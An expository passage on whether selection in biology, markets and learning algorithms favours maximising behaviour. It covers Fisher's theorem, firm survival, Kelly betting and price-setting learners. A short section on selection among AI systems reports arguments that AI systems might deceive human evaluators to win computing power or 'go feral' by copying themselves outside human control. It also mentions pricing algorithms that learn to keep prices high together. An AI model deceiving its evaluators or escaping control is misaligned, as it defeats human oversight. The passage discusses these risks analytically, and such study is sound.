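The biologist Peter Hammerstein has compared an evolving population to a streetcar, and argued that such states are only temporary stops. Eventually a mutation may arise that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, and the population moves on. The last stop, in his theory, is a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts this, but points out that a population reaches this equilibrium only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur, and theory can't guarantee either.

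Selection does not always push populations towards the best individual traits. In rock–paper–scissors games, which some lizards and bacteria in effect play, each type replaces the last without bringing the population any closer to a best trait. Such cases may be rare or common in nature, and only observation can settle which.

### Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links

Some biologists have hoped to defend maximisation with a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that selection raises average fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness divided by the average. If a tenth of a herd is fast and the rest are slow, and fast animals have 1.2 surviving offspring each while slow ones have 1.0, the variance is 0.0036 and the average is 1.02. Selection therefore raises the average by about 0.0035 if nothing else changes.

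But suppose the extra dust from the new fast zebras lowers every zebra's fitness by 0.01, and average fitness falls as a result. Fisher's theorem is still true, because it covers only the change due to shifting gene frequencies, with each gene's effect held at its old value. The dust's effect belongs to the rest of the change, which Fisher attributed to the environment.

Birch objects that selection caused the dust too, by making fast zebras more common, so the part Fisher isolated is not the whole effect of selection. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018), the biologist Alan Grafen replies that selection has no foresight, so a measure of what it does at one moment should leave out later changes in each gene's effect on fitness. He sets aside fitness maximisation in that paper and defends the more modest idea that selection is an improving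 process. On either view, the theorem gives no reason to expect that the herd, or any zebra in it, will end up at maximum fitness.

In his earlier, more ambitious Formal Darwinism project, Grafen sought to connect the mathematics of gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use for rational choice, and he proved four links between them. The quantity to be maximised is expected relative fitness, and the options are the traits the modeller regards as possible.

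- If every individual has the best trait in the set, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no other trait in the set would spread if it appeared.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there are still no differences to act on, but a better trait would spread.
- If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene goes with relative fitness.
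- If there are no differences to act on and no trait in the set would spread, every individual has the best trait.

The proofs assume no mutation, fair transmission of genes, and the same circumstances for every individual. The original version also assumes that one individual's trait has no effect on another's fitness, which excludes every encounter in which the drives for payoff and for advantage could lead to different acts. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour. In that version, the quantity to be maximised is *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on others in proportion to their relatedness. By Hamilton's reasoning, relatedness to rivals is slightly negative in a small population, so an individual maximising inclusive fitness there would sometimes give up some of its own fitness to harm them.

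Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that populations settle where everyone does best. In the sickle-cell example, the population has settled, yet fitness differences remain. Conversely, if everyone had exactly one sickle-cell gene, everyone would have the best combination and selection would have nothing to act on, but the population would not be settled, because half of the next generation would have either two copies or none. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases.

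Birch concludes that theory alone supports none of the four claims, though he thinks it would be hasty to call them all false. He suggests that biologists instead work backwards from traits that are close to the best available. When they find such a trait, they can infer that unusual conditions held in its past, such as a stable environment or simple inheritance, and then look for evidence of them.

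### Firms that survive

Milton Friedman gave the best-known economic version of the argument in 1953. He reasoned that firms which happen to behave as profit maximisers will prosper and grow while others lose resources, so economists may assume that firms maximise profit whatever their managers intend.

Three years earlier, Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm stays in business if it makes a profit, even if it doesn't make the largest possible one. He wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

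Survival may not even be evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If firms' fortunes were this random, a few firms would last for generations by luck alone, so a firm's age is little evidence of skill unless we know how many others started out with it.

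Friedman's argument does work under some conditions. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximisers grow fastest and come to dominate. But if prices respond to what firms do, which firms are most profitable can change as they grow. A method that uses a lot of oil may be the most profitable until the firms using it become so large that they drive up the price of oil. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that such a market may never settle, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

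Selection may not favour profit-maximisers when firms have market power. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm may give up some profit in a way that hurts its profit-maximising competitors more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than those competitors.

The price game between two sellers illustrates this. Two profit maximisers earn 32 each. If one becomes an advantage maximiser and cuts its price, it earns 29.25 and its rival earns 28.1. Suppose a firm's chance of surviving the year is 60 per cent plus one percentage point for each unit of profit. Two profit maximisers then each have a 92 per cent chance. The price cut lowers the advantage maximiser's chance to about 89 per cent, but it lowers the rival's slightly more, to about 88 per cent.

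Whether price cutters become more common depends on who replaces the firms that fail. If an imitator of the surviving rival always replaces the failed firm, price cutting spreads. If there are thousands of such markets and newcomers imitate survivors from all of them, profit maximising spreads, because a profit maximiser is more likely than a price cutter to survive against either kind of rival. Schaffer's result therefore depends on local competition, as do the cases of spite in small groups.

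### Profit maximisers that are sure to fail

A profit maximiser can also fail without any rival harming it. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999), a firm's earnings vary at random, and the firm fails for good if its capital runs out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected total of payments to the firm's owners, with later payments counting for less.

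Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for it, and each additional unit of capital adds less to earnings than the last. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays out all its earnings once its capital reaches a certain level. Because its capital never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it.

Suppose a firm gains 1 each quarter with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, and that the best policy for its owners is to hold no more than 5 in reserve. Five losses in a row will ruin the firm however much it holds at the time, and this has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in any five quarters, however long the firm has been in business. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is therefore below 0.03 per cent. A firm that starts with the same reserve but pays out only 0.1 a quarter, half of its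 average earnings, builds up its reserve and has a better than 60 per cent chance of never failing.

Dutta and Radner also explain why investors would fund the cautious firm. Investors in their model want the highest return, but if potential firms differ enough, the going rate of return is lower than the best firms could offer. An entrepreneur with a good project can then attract funds without maximising profit. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that don't maximise profit, even if new profit maximisers keep arriving.

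The result depends on counting surviving firms, whereas biologists count offspring, since every animal dies. If the owners of profit-maximising firms spent their dividends on founding more firms with the same policy, the policy could spread even though each firm would eventually fail. The model also leaves out takeovers and any chance to raise new capital in a crisis. It does show that maximising profit and maximising the chance of survival are different policies, so selection for survival gives no reason to expect firms to maximise profit.

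Investors face a similar choice. Suppose someone can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, which rises by 20 per cent per toss, but leaves a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money after ten tosses. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time makes it grow by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run, faster than staking any other fixed fraction. This is the Kelly rule, and Blume and Easley explain that asset markets likewise favour traders whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. Some rational traders have other goals, such as spending more now, and lose out to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

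Selection does favour accurate beliefs when traders are equally patient and can buy insurance against every possible event. Traders with correct beliefs then end up with all the wealth, because the others keep paying for returns in events that don't occur. If some of this insurance is unavailable, traders with mistaken beliefs can survive, and even drive out those with correct ones.

### Dying together

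In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015), rational agents die out because they all make the same choice. Kuhle gives the example of two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. Every rational passenger boards the well-maintained ferry, while the irrational passengers split between the two. If the well-maintained ferry happens to sink, all the rational passengers die, but some of the irrational ones probably survive.

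In the model, agents choose between two technologies, A and B, in every period. A is the right choice with probability P, which is above one half, and everyone who chooses wrongly disappears. Rational agents always choose A. If P is 0.9, the chance that any of them remain after 50 periods is about 0.5 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. Agents who choose A 90 per cent of the time each have an 82 per cent chance of surviving a period, compared with 90 per cent for rational agents. But some of them survive each period, because some have chosen whichever technology turns out to be right.

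A type that mixes the two choices loses agents most slowly in the long run if it chooses A with probability 0.9. In ten typical periods, nine favour A and one favours B, so a type that chooses A with probability φ keeps a share φ⁹ × (1 − φ) of its agents. This share is largest at φ = 0.9, where it is still only about 4 per cent. Kuhle assumes an infinite population, of which some fraction always remains, but a group of 1,000 would shrink to about 39 after those ten periods and would soon die out unless the survivors had offspring.

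The mixers' advantage depends on all agents facing the same risk. If the right technology varied from agent to agent, rational agents would lose 10 per cent of their number in each period and the mixers 18 per cent, so the rational type would win. "Rational" here means only that an agent maximises its own chance of survival. An agent that cared about the long-run survival of its type would randomise too. Kuhle extends the argument to investors. Those who hold the same well-diversified portfolio go bankrupt in the same crash, while a few who each put everything into one randomly chosen asset survive.

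### Learners that avoid dominated acts, and learners that don't

Algorithms that learn from experience now set many prices and place many bids, and economists have asked whether learning does for them what selection was supposed to do for firms. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026), a learner avoids domination if it almost never takes an action when a single alternative would have been better in nearly every past round. When all the players in a finite game learn this way, they almost entirely stop using any strategy that would be removed by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies, as the similar theorem for selection would suggest.

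Nisan and Zerah apply this to two sellers competing on price. Elimination in rounds leaves only prices close to the competitive one, so domination-avoiding sellers can't keep prices high together. In earlier simulations by other researchers, sellers that used a method called Q-learning did keep them high, and gained about 70 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. A Q-learner takes account of the later effects of its actions, so it can learn that cutting its price today starts a price war, whereas a domination-avoiding learner can't pass up an immediate gain for a later one.

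The sellers that avoid dominated acts therefore earn less than those that don't. An act that is dominated in a single round may be part of the best plan for the whole game, so a modeller who assumes agents avoid dominated acts has to decide which game the agents are playing. The theorem also rules out no acts in games where none are dominated, such as rock–paper–scissors.

Many learning algorithms have a different guarantee, called *no regret*. In the long run, the learner does at least as well on average as it would have done by sticking to any one action. This does not ensure that it avoids dominated acts. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret learners that end up playing only strictly dominated strategies.

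For example, suppose two drivers meet every day on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep to the same side, and 0 otherwise. Driving with the handbrake on takes 0.1 off either result, so it is strictly dominated. If both drivers keep left on odd days and right on even days, always with the handbrake on, each averages 0.9. Either driver would have averaged only 0.5 by always keeping left, or always keeping right, with the handbrake off. So neither driver has any regret in the technical sense, although both do something dominated every day.

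A learner can meet the guarantee with the handbrake on because the guarantee compares its record only with fixed actions, and no fixed action would have kept up with the daily change of side. A stricter standard, *no internal regret*, requires that the learner would not have done better by replacing any one action with another every time it came up. Both drivers fail to meet it, since releasing the handbrake would have gained them 0.1 a day. Nisan and Zerah prove that learners who meet the stricter standard always avoid domination. They also prove that learners with only the weaker guarantee can keep prices as high as they like in a market where customers have to buy from one seller or the other.

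### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, pass on their features, and differ in how often people keep and copy them, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and eager for power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet has often produced meek and obedient animals because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. They expect selfishness only if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control, which they agree would be very dangerous. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives, which serves as its fitness. Unlike random mutation, design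 can lead anywhere, so fitness may fall over generations, even towards zero. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a line of successors identical to itself, fitness approaches the highest value the systems can reach. But if deceiving the human evaluators earns a system more computing power than its abilities alone would, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests that objective tests would reduce this risk. The outcome thus depends on what the selectors reward, and a general drive to beat rivals would follow only if they rewarded finishing ahead.

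### What a modeller may assume

Modellers can reasonably assume that individuals avoid a strictly dominated act if they inherit their behaviour, the situation has come up often over many generations, and a better alternative has arisen by mutation. The loss from the act must also be large enough for selection to outweigh chance, and those who avoid the act must face the same mix of opponents and the same luck as those who don't.

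A modeller can assume that individuals make the best reply to what others do only if two further conditions hold. The population must have settled instead of cycling, and inheritance must allow the best trait to become common, which it doesn't in the sickle-cell case. Birch's advice to treat such an assumption as a hypothesis about one trait in one species, and to test the conditions separately, applies here.

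The modeller must then decide what the individuals appear to maximise, which depends on how selection works in the case at hand.

| Conditions | What successful types appear to maximise |
|---|---|
| Large population, random meetings, hidden drives, separate luck | Their own expected payoff |
| Small closed population in which everyone competes with everyone | Their lead over the average of the others |
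| Frequent meetings with their own type | A mixture of their own payoff and the payoff if both did the same |
| Luck that strikes a whole type at once | The long-run growth rate of the type |
| Firms that fail for good when their capital runs out | Their chance of never running out |

Modellers have grounds to treat individuals as maximising competitive advantage only in a small, closed population. Even there, the advantage has to be over the whole population, not just the current opponent.

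None of these conditions justifies an assumption about aims. A firm that adds a fixed 20 per cent to its costs may look like a profit maximiser while 20 per cent happens to be the best margin. If a new tax changed the best margin, a manager who followed the rule would still add 20 per cent, whereas one who aimed at profit would adjust. Alchian thought economists could still predict how the industry would change, though not how each firm would, because firms whose margins happened to suit the tax would grow and the others would shrink.

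How long that prediction takes to come true depends on how fast firms fail and new ones replace them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should put the selection process into their models.
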